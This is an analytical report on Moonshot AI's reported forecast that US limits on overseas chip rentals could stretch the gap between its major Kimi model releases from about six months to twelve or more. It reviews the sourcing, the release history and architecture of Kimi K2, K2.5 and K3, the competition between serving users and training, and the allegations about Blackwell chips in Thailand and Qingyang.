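# Moonshot AI's forecast that its major model releases could slow from six to twelve months

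## What Reuters reported, and the background needed to read it

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that develops the Kimi family of large language models, which write text and computer code. Since July 2025 it has released a major new model about every six months. Reuters reported on 26 November 2026, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that Moonshot expects this interval could grow to twelve months or longer if it loses access to computing power outside China. The United States bars the sale of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, and some of those companies have rented the chips in foreign data centres instead. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for such rentals when they involve large amounts of computing power.

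### The forecast

The forecast applies only if Moonshot's overseas access is "cut off entirely". It does not cover a partial loss, such as Moonshot keeping half of its rented chips or some of its suppliers obtaining licences, and it does not include an estimate of how likely a complete loss is. The figure of "twelve months or more" is a minimum, with no upper limit given.

Reuters also reported that capacity inside China could not fill the gap. The forecast depends heavily on this claim, because if Moonshot could move its work to Chinese data centres within a few weeks, losing the foreign ones would cost it money and cause some inconvenience but would not delay its major releases by half a year.

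The coverage varies slightly in how firmly it states the forecast. Reuters writes in its opening sentence that the interval "could double". The Business Times, a Singapore newspaper that carried the story, writes in a photo caption that Moonshot expects the interval "to stretch". Reuters' wording is safer to quote because it is less firm.

Reuters also reported that Kimi K4, the next major model, could slip to around the middle of 2027. Kimi K3 came out in mid-July 2026, so a six-month interval would put K4 in mid-January 2027 and a twelve-month interval would put it in mid-July. The K4 date therefore matches the slower schedule, but it came from the same person as the twelve-month figure, so it doesn't independently confirm it.

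*Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) relayed a July report that K4 would be significantly larger than K3 and that Moonshot was seeking more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow Chinese companies to buy. If the report is right, Moonshot's need for computing power was rising when the new rule arrived.

### Who said it

One person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations gave Reuters the twelve-month interval and the K4 date. A separate person described the company's search for alternatives, which includes Europe and Chinese-made chips. Reuters did not name either person. Moonshot did not immediately comment and was not known to have replied publicly as of early December 2026.

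Reuters had one source for Moonshot's forecast. The story's opening sentence credits "people familiar with the matter", but that sentence also covers a delay at Z.AI, a rival Chinese developer, for which Reuters had other sources.

Reuters thus reported an internal expectation, relayed anonymously, which is a different kind of evidence from a company announcement. When a company announces a schedule, a named officer vouches for it, and customers or investors can hold the company to it. Here the reader cannot tell whether "twelve months" comes from a planning document or one engineer's rough estimate, or why the source passed it on. But an anonymous insider may be franker than a press office, since a company about to sell shares has little reason to volunteer that its next product might be six months late.

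Moonshot's executives have spoken on the record about computing power, though not about this forecast. The company's president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum earlier in 2026, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026). Huang Zhenxin, who runs Kimi's business with corporate customers, took questions from reporters on 21 July 2026, a few days after the K3 launch. *被马斯克视为“竞争对手”，月之暗面公开回应外界质疑* (Lü, 2026) reports him saying that the team had prepared for heavy traffic, but that demand had still gone far beyond its expectations. Moonshot chose to serve paying customers and temporarily restricted new registrations. The company has therefore acknowledged the shortage publicly, but the claim that it could double the interval between major releases rests on the anonymous source.

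An episode from the same year gives some idea of how reliable anonymous reports about Moonshot's timing are. At the beginning of August 2026, there was a report that the company could apply for a Hong Kong stock market listing that month. TechNode's *Insider says report of Moonshot AI filing for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who called this untrue. On 3 September, TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) reported that the company had applied that week. If both items are right, the August report was correct about the plan but wrong about the date by days or weeks. This is only one case, but an error of that size would matter little for a forecast measured in half-years.

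In late November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described the same pressure on Chinese developers from both the Commerce Department's rule and American AI companies that are closing off methods their Chinese rivals have relied on. This makes it more plausible that people inside Moonshot are worried, but it doesn't help determine whether the right figure is nine, twelve or eighteen months.

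### Moonshot AI

Yang Zhilin co-founded Moonshot in early 2023 and is its chief executive. He received his degree from Carnegie Mellon University in 2019 (Combs, 2026, *Who is Zhilin Yang?*), and worked at Meta and Google and taught at Tsinghua University before starting Moonshot. The company's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after Yang's favourite Pink Floyd album, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), a news report that ChinaTechNews reprinted.

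Kimi is the name of both the company's chatbot and the models behind it. Kimi K3 drew worldwide attention in July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was then the largest open-source model in the world, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), and Moonshot ranked it behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in overall capability. In October Moonshot released an upgrade, K3.1 Pro, whose improvements included stronger coding, financial research and 3D design, according to Sun's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). Reuters' six-month interval covers only larger releases, not upgrades like K3.1 Pro.

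Moonshot publishes the weights of its main models, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify them. An analyst named Chan, cited by Scientific American, explained that wide adoption extends a developer's influence even when the developer lacks the hardware to serve every user itself, and that limited computing power makes this strategy more attractive. However, the K3 licence requires companies that sell access to hosted models and take in more than $20 million over any twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before they use K3 commercially, according to the investment research site Sacra.

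The company earns money mainly from subscriptions, which consumers and professionals buy, and from software developers, who pay for each use of the models through an application programming interface (API) that lets their programs send requests to Kimi. Huang told reporters in July that the API was the largest part of the business, but gave no figures. After the release of Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, Moonshot told investors that its overseas revenue had overtaken its domestic revenue and that its paying users had grown fourfold, KrASIA reported.

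Revenue has grown very quickly, though nearly every figure comes from unnamed people or from estimates. *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* cites people who put annual recurring revenue (current subscription and usage income scaled up to a full year) at $200 million in April 2026 and $300 million in June. Sacra put the company's October valuation of about $50 billion at roughly 50 times August's annualised revenue, which implies revenue of about $1 billion. Moonshot's target for the end of 2026 was $2 billion.

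Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026). K4 would have appeared at about the same time on the old six-month schedule, but on the slower one it would come after the listing, and investors would have to buy shares based on K3 and its upgrades. KrASIA, in *Moonshot AI's IPO needs a new story after Kimi K3*, had already identified computing power as the company's next constraint, and suggested limited capacity as one possible reason K3 fell out of the top ten in a ranking of model usage. The listing could also produce better evidence about the forecast, because companies that apply confidentially in Hong Kong have to publish their documents before they sell shares, and those documents normally discuss business risks.

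### Models, chips and controls

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns from data, and their count is the usual measure of its size. In *Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3*, Zhang Weilan (2026) reported that a Moonshot representative compared parameters to the connections between neurons in a brain and said that more of them "can raise the upper bound of capability". Larger models also need more hardware. According to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese explainer on how Moonshot built K3, the model has 2.78 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.56 terabytes at two bytes each. Just holding one copy in memory takes about 70 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

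K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its parameters sit in 896 separate blocks, called experts, and the model activates about 16 of them for each token (a word or fragment of a word) it processes. It uses about 104 billion parameters, under 4% of the total, for each token. It therefore needs far less computation than a conventional model of the same size, although the hardware still has to store all the parameters.

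Training is the computation that sets the model's parameters. It includes experiments to settle the design, the main run over a huge body of text, and later rounds in which the model practises tasks and is scored. During training, the chips must store several other sets of numbers besides the parameters, tens of terabytes in total, and developers spread the work over thousands of chips. Moonshot has not disclosed the number or type of chips it used for K3's main run, or how long the run took, so outsiders have to estimate how much computing power a Kimi model needs.

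Inference is running a finished model to answer users. Each answer costs far less than training, but the cost recurs with every request, and it has risen as people use models as agents that work through long tasks on their own. A complex agent task can consume several million tokens, according to Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026), a commentary on the K3.1 Pro launch. The same commentary put China's total use at about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times the December 2025 level.

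Training and inference can use the same chips, so a company that is short of them has to choose between the two. Huxiu recalled that Moonshot turned down corporate partnerships in 2024 because it lacked computing power, and said research and inference were now competing for the same resources. When K3.1 Pro came out, subscribers on the 199-yuan and 699-yuan monthly plans complained that they reached their usage limits after a few complex tasks. One developer compared two 699-yuan accounts over 49 requests and calculated that the old plan had provided about 1.94 times as much usage as the new one. That is a small test and may not hold for other users. Moonshot also cut its API prices by about a third at the same launch. A company that loses chips can protect its next model by serving fewer customers, or protect its income by training more slowly, so a forecast of twelve months between releases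 depends on how it divides the chips it has.

Developers often rent chips because building a data centre takes a lot of capital, electricity and time. A cloud provider supplies the data centre and charges by the hour for each chip. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell-generation chip, rented for $7.72 an hour at the end of October 2026, according to one price index reported by The Business Times. At that rate, renting a thousand of them for thirty days would cost about $5.6 million. Chinese companies have had another reason to rent, since they could not legally buy the same chips.

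The obstacle is an export control, a rule that bars certain goods, software or technology from going to certain countries or buyers without a government licence. The United States introduced controls on advanced AI chips for China in 2022. Rules about shipments don't stop an engineer in Beijing from using a chip in a foreign data centre over the internet, because the chip never enters China. The November 2026 rule is aimed at this remote use.

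Reuters also covered distillation, in which a developer sends a more capable model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than working out from scratch how to get such answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have been trying to stop others from distilling their models, and Reuters reported that their safeguards had slowed Chinese development, with Z.AI as the main example. In July, Huang denied that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and credited its performance to Moonshot's own architecture, Lü reported. The twelve-month forecast does not depend on whether he is right, because its only condition concerns overseas computing power. But if Moonshot does use some distillation, tighter safeguards could delay K4 even if the company keeps every chip it rents.

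## July 2025 to July 2026: how often Moonshot has released major models

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the six-month interval in Reuters' story is based on these three releases. K2 and K3 are new base models, meaning Moonshot trained each from scratch. K2.5 is K2 with a second long round of training. The two base models came about twelve months apart, so the interval between major releases is six months only if K2.5 counts as one.

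### The dates

K2 launched sometime between 3 and 17 July 2025, judging by indirect evidence. Moonshot created the model's public code repository on 3 July, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Moonshot's paper *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that by 17 July, users of Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models, had cast over 3,000 votes on K2.

The later launches are easier to date. Willison's blog post *Kimi K2.5* (2026) covered that model's release on 27 January 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, took the K3 date of 16 July 2026 from Moonshot's blog index and Moonshot's post on X.

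| Date | Release | What it was | Days since the last major release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–17 July 2025 | **Kimi K2** | New base model | – |
| October 2025 | Kimi Linear | Small model that tested a design later used in K3 | |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | K2 with added reasoning | |
| 27 January 2026 | **Kimi K2.5** | Further training of K2, adding images and video | 194–208 |
| 16 July 2026 | **Kimi K3** | New base model | 170 |
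| By 27 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Further training of K3 | |

The table shows the major releases in bold and does not list all of Moonshot's models. The two intervals average between 182 and 189 days, so "six months" is a fair description. Moonshot published K3's weights on 26 July, ten days after the model went live, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper that analyses the released files. Counting to that day instead would make the second interval 180 days.

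Two intervals are very little evidence of a regular release schedule. If they were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the average time between releases would run from below zero to about 380 days, which includes the twelve months that Moonshot now fears. The calculation is crude because companies plan their releases, but the record is still too short to show how much the interval varies in an ordinary year, and therefore how long K4 would have to take to count as late.

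### Kimi K2: a new base model

K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 32 billion for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and general knowledge. Its context length, the amount of text it could process at once, was 128,000 tokens.

The main technical novelty was the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of text. Moonshot had found that an optimiser called Muon got much better results than the widely used AdamW from the same amount of computation, but that large training runs with Muon tended to become unstable. The instability arose in attention, the part of the network that scores each pair of tokens to set how much each token draws on the ones before it. In a trial with a 53-billion-parameter model, the highest scores quickly passed 1,000, a level that usually causes sudden jumps in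 the model's error and occasionally ruins the run.

Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, caps the scores at 100. Attention runs in parallel units called heads. After each training step, the software finds the highest score S in each head and calculates γ = min(1, 100/S). A score is the product of two vectors, a query and a key, which come from two separate sets of weights. The software multiplies both sets by √γ, which multiplies the score by γ. If a head's highest score is 400, for example, γ is 0.25, both sets of weights halve, and the score falls to 100. If the highest score is already under 100, γ is 1 and the weights don't change.

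This addition turned Muon into "MuonClip", and K2's training with it ran from start to finish without a single jump in the error. Unstable training can delay a release, because a developer whose run breaks down may have to return to an earlier saved copy of the model and repeat part of the work.

Several other choices in K2 saved computation. The model has 384 experts and activates eight per token, a ratio of 48 to 1. In the Kimi Team's smaller experiments, a network with a ratio of 8 to 1 needed 1.69 times as much computation to reach the same level of error. The team also used half as many attention heads as DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model whose general layout K2 follows. Doubling the heads would have reduced the error by only 0.5% to 1.2% but raised the computation needed to answer a user at the full context length by 83%.

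The team also got more out of its text by having a language model rewrite it in different styles. In its test on factual questions, ten passes over the original text gave 23.76% correct answers, while a single pass over ten rewritten versions gave 28.94%.

After pretraining, Moonshot trained K2 to act as an agent. It collected more than 3,000 real software tools, generated over 20,000 artificial ones, and produced examples of agents using them. Moonshot then used reinforcement learning, the rounds of scored practice. Programs could check the answers in mathematics and coding. For creative writing and other matters of taste, K2 compared pairs of its own answers and picked the better one.

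The Kimi Team wrote that training often has to proceed while the available resources change, and it built a training system that runs on any multiple of 32 machines, each with eight chips. With such a system, a company with an uncertain supply of chips can lose part of a cluster and continue training more slowly on the rest, without redesigning the run.

### Kimi K2.5: the same base, trained again

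Moonshot built K2.5 by training K2 further, rather than by creating a new base model. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) says the main training stage "continues from a near-end Kimi K2 checkpoint". A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* announcement also described the model as K2 with continued pretraining.

But the second round was about as long as the first. K2.5 was trained on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, compared with 15.5 trillion for K2. The language network was the same size, so each token took about the same computation, and the main run for K2.5 must have used nearly as much in total as K2's. The Kimi Team put the efficiency of training on text and images together at 90% of that for text alone.

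Moonshot saved preparation work on K2.5 by keeping K2's architecture and optimiser and using the same training infrastructure with minimal changes. It did not have to repeat the experiments that had settled the number of experts and attention heads, or find out whether a trillion-parameter network would train stably. K2.5 was still much more than a routine upgrade, though it was not a new base model.

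The largest addition was vision. Moonshot attached an encoder, a smaller network that turns images and video into a form the language model can process. Developers had usually added images late in training and in large amounts. Moonshot compared three schedules with the same total number of text and image tokens, and the best one used images from the start, at only 10% of the mix. It led in five of the six areas measured, sometimes narrowly, and trailed by a tenth of a point in the sixth, text reasoning.

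Reinforcement learning on images also improved the model's results on text. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 84.3% to 86.4%, and its scores on two other text tests rose by about two points. The context length doubled to about 262,000 tokens.

K2.5 could also divide a job among as many as 100 copies of itself, a feature that Moonshot called Agent Swarm. During training, only the coordinating model learned, while the helpers stayed fixed. Its reward had three parts:

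- a bonus for creating helpers, since the coordinator otherwise tended to do everything itself
- a bonus for subtasks that the helpers finished, to discourage it from creating helpers for no purpose
- the quality of the final result

Moonshot gradually reduced the two bonuses to zero, so that by the end only the result counted. On a test of broad web searches, the swarm raised accuracy from 72.8% to 79.0% and cut the time by a factor of up to 4.5. It doesn't necessarily use less computation, because the helpers all work at once. The team did reduce computation by alternating between training with and without a limit on answer length, which shortened K2 Thinking's answers by 25% to 30% with almost no loss of quality.

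### Kimi K3: a new and larger base model

| | K2 | K2.5 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 1.04 trillion, plus a vision encoder | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 32 billion | 32 billion | 104 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 93 |
| Experts (active per token) | 384 (8) | 384 (8) | 896 (16) |
| Pretraining tokens | 15.5 trillion | about 15 trillion more | not disclosed at launch |
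| Context length in tokens | 128,000 | 262,144 | 1,048,576 |

K3 has 50% more layers than K2, and most of its layers are of a new type, so Moonshot could not simply have continued training from a K2 checkpoint. K3 also uses more than three times as many active parameters per token. The Beijing Municipal Government called it a "next-generation foundation LLM" with an architecture that Moonshot had developed itself.

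The new type of layer is Kimi Delta Attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so it has to keep a record of all of them, and both the memory and the work grow as the text gets longer. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a technical commentary, explains the alternative. Each head keeps a single table S of 128 by 128 numbers, which never grows. A new token brings a key k, which works like an address, and a value v, which is the content to store there. The table then changes as follows:

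S_new = (I − β k kᵀ) · Diag(α) · S_old + β k vᵀ

First, the 128 numbers in α, each between 0 and 1, fade the old contents row by row. The term with k kᵀ then removes what the table already holds at that address, and the last term writes in the new value. β controls the strength of both the removal and the write.

A fixed-size table can't reproduce an exact word from hundreds of pages earlier, so K3 combines 69 of these layers with 24 that use a compressed form of ordinary attention. Using the commentary's figure of 1,152 bytes per token for each ordinary layer, a conversation that fills the whole context needs about 29 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 112 if all 93 layers used ordinary attention. Moonshot can therefore serve more long conversations on the same chips.

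K3 also uses Attention Residuals, which let a layer draw directly on the output of much earlier layers, whereas a conventional network passes everything along one layer at a time. K3 has 896 experts, and during training some tend to receive most of the tokens while others learn nothing. The earlier remedy adjusted each expert's share by a fixed amount after every step, which is either too slow or overshoots with so many experts. Moonshot replaced it with Quantile Balancing, which calculates the necessary correction from the scores in each batch. Moonshot also trained K3 with a new version of Muon that treats each attention head separately.

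Moonshot says in the abstract of its K3 technical report that its new architecture, data and training methods together give about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of K2. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* defines this as the improvement in the model for a given amount of computation. Moonshot measured the figure itself. If it is right, better methods made up for much of the computing power that the company lacked, but it used the gain to build a bigger model rather than to release one sooner.

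The later stages of training grew as well. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine specialist models and then trained K3 to reproduce what they could do. There was one specialist for each combination of three fields (general tasks, agent work and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. This distillation used Moonshot's own models and is separate from the dispute over distilling American ones. For training and evaluation, Moonshot also created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where an agent's mistakes do no harm.

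Work on K3 began well before K2.5 came out. In October 2025, three months before K2.5 and nine months before K3, Moonshot introduced Kimi Delta Attention in Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model it built to test the design at a smaller scale. K3 therefore took considerably longer to develop than the 170 days between the K2.5 and K3 launches. Because the projects overlap, a sudden loss of chips would affect more than the next model, and Moonshot could protect that model for a while by taking chips from the one after it.

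### K3's ranking at launch and since

K3 took first place on Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which covers the visible part of websites and apps, with a score of 1,679. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reported that this put it ahead of Claude Fable 5. On the broader Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, K3 came fourth of 580 models in its first weeks with 57.1 points, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Claude Fable 5 scored 59.9, GPT-5.6 Sol 58.9 and the next open model, GLM-5.2, 51.1.

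Moonshot's own assessment was similar, and it conceded in its launch post that users would notice the gap to the two leading models. In the company's tests, K3 beat both on some tasks, including a set of very long programming jobs called SWE-Marathon, where it scored 42.0 against 35.0 for Fable 5. However, the K3 model card notes that Fable 5 hit fallbacks on 35% of the tasks, meaning that it refused a request and an older Anthropic model answered instead. This may have lowered Fable 5's score.

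K3.1 Pro followed in late October 2026, a little over three months after K3. Moonshot made it by training K3 further, and kept the same total parameters, active parameters and context length. It entered the Artificial Analysis index in fourth place with 55 points, 11 more than K3, according to *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model*. This implies a score of 44 for K3, which had scored 57.1 in July. The two K3 scores differ because the July figure comes from version 4.1 of the index and Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 in October, so only the ranks are comparable.

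Moonshot also limited K3.1 Pro's cybersecurity ability by removing related data from parts of its training. The model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a comparable version without the restriction scored 90.5%. K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in late October, but it has probably dropped since. By 17 November, Artificial Analysis ranked two models released that month, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, first and second.

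The upgrade kept Moonshot near the top of the ranking without a new base model. So even if K4 takes twelve months, the company could release an upgraded K3 in the meantime, provided it has enough chips for further training.

### Six months or twelve

The length of the "usual" interval depends on which releases count:

| Releases counted | Intervals |
|---|---|
| New base models only (K2, K3) | 364–378 days |
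| Reuters' major releases (K2, K2.5, K3) | 194–208 and 170 days |
| Major releases and K3.1 Pro | 194–208, 170 and about 103 days |

There are good reasons to count K2.5 as a major release, since its training used about as many tokens as K2's and added vision. K3.1 Pro is harder to classify. Like K2.5, it was made by further training an existing base model, and it brought a large gain on the index. But it kept K3's size and context length. Moonshot also raised the version number by less, though version numbers are partly marketing. If K3.1 Pro counts as major, Moonshot's major releases were becoming more frequent until the new US rule arrived.

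The distinction matters most for K4, which would be significantly larger than K3, according to the July report that Chen relayed. A model can't gain that many parameters through ordinary further training, so K4 would almost certainly be a new base model. Moonshot released its last two base models a year apart. Releasing K4 in January 2027 would have halved that interval for a bigger model, while a release in the middle of 2027 would only match it.

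So a twelve-month wait would double the interval between major releases, but it would be about normal for base models. The forecast could still be right, because Moonshot had far more money in late 2026 than in 2025 and may have had a realistic plan to build K4 in six months, especially if the work began before K3 came out. The person who spoke to Reuters may have been comparing the new date with that plan. But if K4 appears in July 2027, the date alone won't be enough to conclude that a loss of chips delayed it.

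The release record also suggests that a slowdown could show up as a missing release between K3 and K4. Between K2 and K3, Moonshot released K2.5, which put the existing base through a second full-length round of training. A comparable round for K3 would take far more computation than K2.5 did, since every token passes through more than three times as many active parameters. If Moonshot loses its overseas chips, it may not have enough computing power for both that round and K4, and it could skip the intermediate release.

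## July to mid-November 2026: where Moonshot's computing power came from

Moonshot ran short of computing power within three days of launching Kimi K3 and stopped selling new consumer subscriptions on 19 July 2026. The company announced the shortage itself but has not disclosed where its chips are. Evidence of their location comes from a White House official, several unnamed people and loan documents that Moonshot disputes. This evidence makes it likely that Moonshot used some Nvidia Blackwell chips outside China, but it doesn't show how many.

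### The subscription pause

*月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅* (Yang Liang, 2026) reprinted Moonshot's notice in full. The company wrote that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its estimates and were approaching the limit of its existing clusters, the groups of linked chips it runs models on. It said it was immediately pausing new consumer subscriptions, using all its computing power to serve current subscribers, and adding capacity as fast as it could. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) quoted a shorter post on X in which the company wrote, "Our GPUs are feeling it." GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips developers use to train and run AI models.

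Moonshot paused only new consumer plans and did not suspend other ways of using K3, according to Subscription Insider's *Moonshot AI Pauses New Kimi Subscriptions to Protect Existing Members*, so the pause was narrower than some headlines suggested. Existing subscribers kept their access, though Shen reported that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models.

Moonshot promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as new capacity arrived, but gave no timetable. It is unclear when sales fully resumed, but they probably had by late October, when a developer compared the usage limits of an old and a new 699-yuan plan. In its July notice, Moonshot had announced that it would sell future subscribers its chat products and Kimi Code, its programming tool, as separate packages so that it could match computing power to demand more precisely. A programming agent can use far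 more tokens than a person asking questions, so a single package makes it hard to predict how much capacity each new customer will need.

This was the second shortage in six months. After K2.5 came out in January, Moonshot's per-minute token quotas for API customers quickly became tight. Some corporate clients made spending commitments and prepaid guarantees worth tens of millions of dollars to get priority, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026), citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian. Those payments gave Moonshot money to rent more chips, but also committed it to serving these customers before using the chips for anything else.

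The K3 shortage came while only Moonshot could run the model. It published the weights in late July, about a week after the pause began, which let other companies host K3 on their own hardware. DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026) reported that Alibaba's cloud business and Huawei's Ascend chips supported the model almost immediately. In early August, GitHub (2026) began offering K3 to its programming customers from servers run by Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, so those customers' requests don't use Moonshot's chips. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* described this as turning other companies' computing power into a competitive advantage.

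Open weights therefore relieve some of the pressure on Moonshot's inference capacity, though Moonshot may earn less from customers who use another host. They don't reduce the computing power needed for training, so Moonshot still has to find the chips to train K4 itself.

### How users and the next model compete for chips

A common rule of thumb is that processing a token for a user (inference) takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, while training on a token takes about six, because training also has to calculate how to adjust each parameter. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so inference would take about 208 billion operations per token and training about 624 billion.

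Suppose Moonshot trained a model of K3's size on 15.5 trillion tokens, as many as it used for K2. By this rule, the run would take as much computation as processing about 46 trillion tokens for users. China as a whole was using about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026. If Moonshot handled 1% of that, about nine days of use would take as much computation as the entire training run. The 1% is only an illustrative assumption, and actual computing needs would differ because inference systems can reuse earlier work when a user sends the same text again, but tend to use chips less efficiently than training does. Still, a popular model can take up as much computing power as its successor needs.

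The July notice shows that Moonshot prioritised serving subscribers in an emergency. By putting all existing computing power into this, Moonshot probably meant the chips it had set aside for inference, perhaps with some borrowed from research. It can't have meant every chip it had, because the API stayed open and the company finished training K3.1 Pro by late October.

Moonshot had also finished training K3 by the time of the shortage, so the chips from that run should have been free. Either it had already assigned them to other projects, or it could not easily use them to serve customers, or there were too few of them to end the shortage. Any of these would mean Moonshot had little spare capacity in July, four months before the US rule on overseas rentals.

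Inference is easier to move than training. A company can serve users from many small clusters in different places, each holding a complete copy of the model, and add them one at a time. The main training run needs thousands of chips with very fast links between them. If Moonshot lost its largest overseas clusters, it could probably replace some of the inference capacity from scattered suppliers, but replacing a site large enough to train K4 would be much harder.

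This competition also means that a successful release can delay the next one, even if Moonshot loses no chips. K2.5 and K3 each brought in more users than Moonshot could serve, at the point when it would have wanted to use chips for the next model.

### The Thailand allegation

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the most specific public claim about Moonshot's overseas chips. On 22 July he wrote on X that the company had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), which quoted the post, reported that neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment. Its headline is firmer than the post, since Kratsios wrote only that Moonshot "likely" used the chips for training.

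The GB300 combines Nvidia's most powerful Blackwell GPUs with a central processor on one board. Nvidia sells it mainly in racks of 72 linked GPUs, which suit large training runs.

Kratsios claimed that Moonshot acquired servers, without saying which country they were in. He separately claimed that it used chips in Thailand, which could mean renting them over the internet. Only the second claim is clearly about overseas compute. The difference between buying and renting also matters legally, because the United States barred the sale of Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, while Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, still described remote rental as an open loophole in early November.

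The sentence doesn't include the number of chips, the supplier or a date. It would be true whether Moonshot used thousands of GB300s in Thailand for months or a few dozen for a short test. The scale of use is the most important missing fact for the twelve-month forecast, because losing a test cluster would hardly delay K4, while losing the main training site could delay it by months.

Kratsios's accusation carries some weight because he made it publicly under his own name and the US government can draw on export records and intelligence that journalists don't have. American officials had also spent months examining whether Chinese companies were getting advanced chips through subsidiaries abroad. But the administration was arguing for tighter controls, and the accusation supported its case. *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* (Li, 2026) reported the next day that the US government was investigating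 whether Moonshot had trained K3 on restricted GB300s outside China. Officials therefore thought the question worth pursuing but had not yet settled it.

### K3's training chips and the plans for K4

A week after Kratsios's post, Ferreira (2026) reported in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that Moonshot had bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models. He attributed this to the US government, so the article shouldn't count as independent confirmation of what Kratsios said. According to the headline, Moonshot got around both Chinese import controls and American export controls. If that is right, Moonshot had a reason in both countries to keep quiet about its hardware.

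Moonshot reported in its K2 paper that it trained the model on Nvidia H800s, a version of the older H100 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. It didn't give the size or location of the cluster. Moonshot has therefore documented training a trillion-parameter model without Blackwell chips, but it has published nothing comparable for K3.

The other late-July report was The Information's account of a significantly larger K4, which Chen relayed on 29 July. The Information reported that Moonshot was seeking "additional" access to Blackwell chips, which implies that the company already had some. The report appeared four months before anyone publicly mentioned a twelve-month interval, so whoever described the K4 plans was not simply explaining a delay that had already become likely.

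Larger models benefit from Blackwell chips partly because of memory. One copy of K3 would fill about 70 H800s, which have 80 gigabytes each. A Blackwell B300 has up to 288 gigabytes, so about 20 would be enough. Using fewer chips means less data moves between machines, and that movement often limits how fast a very large model runs.

The number of chips needed for a "significantly larger" K4 depends on how Moonshot enlarged the model. Training computation depends on the numbers of active parameters and training tokens, so Moonshot could double K4's total size by adding experts and leave the computation per token almost unchanged. But if it increased both active parameters and training tokens by half, the main run would take 2.25 times as much computation as K3's. The reports don't make clear which approach Moonshot had in mind. If it planned something closer to the second, it would have needed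 considerably more computing power than it had for K3, even without any new US rule.

### The Qingyang servers

Bloomberg obtained the only documents that name Moonshot as a customer for Blackwell chips, and they describe servers inside China. Stan (2026) summarised them on 10 November in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*. According to the documents, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 Super Micro servers with Nvidia B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China and one of the country's national computing hubs. The rent was 432 million yuan, or about $64.8 million.

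Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a distributor of DJI drones, owned the servers. It had borrowed 200 million yuan from Beijing Zhongguancun Bank to buy them, and pledged the servers and its contract with Moonshot as security. It bought them from a company that mainly deals in alcoholic drinks and had recently moved into AI. How that company got the servers is unknown, and Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had a US export licence for them.

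Moonshot disputes the documents. It told Bloomberg it had no business relationship with the owner of the servers and had neither taken part in the financing nor approved it. Nvidia said the companies involved were not its customers and did not get its support, and Super Micro said it did no business with them.

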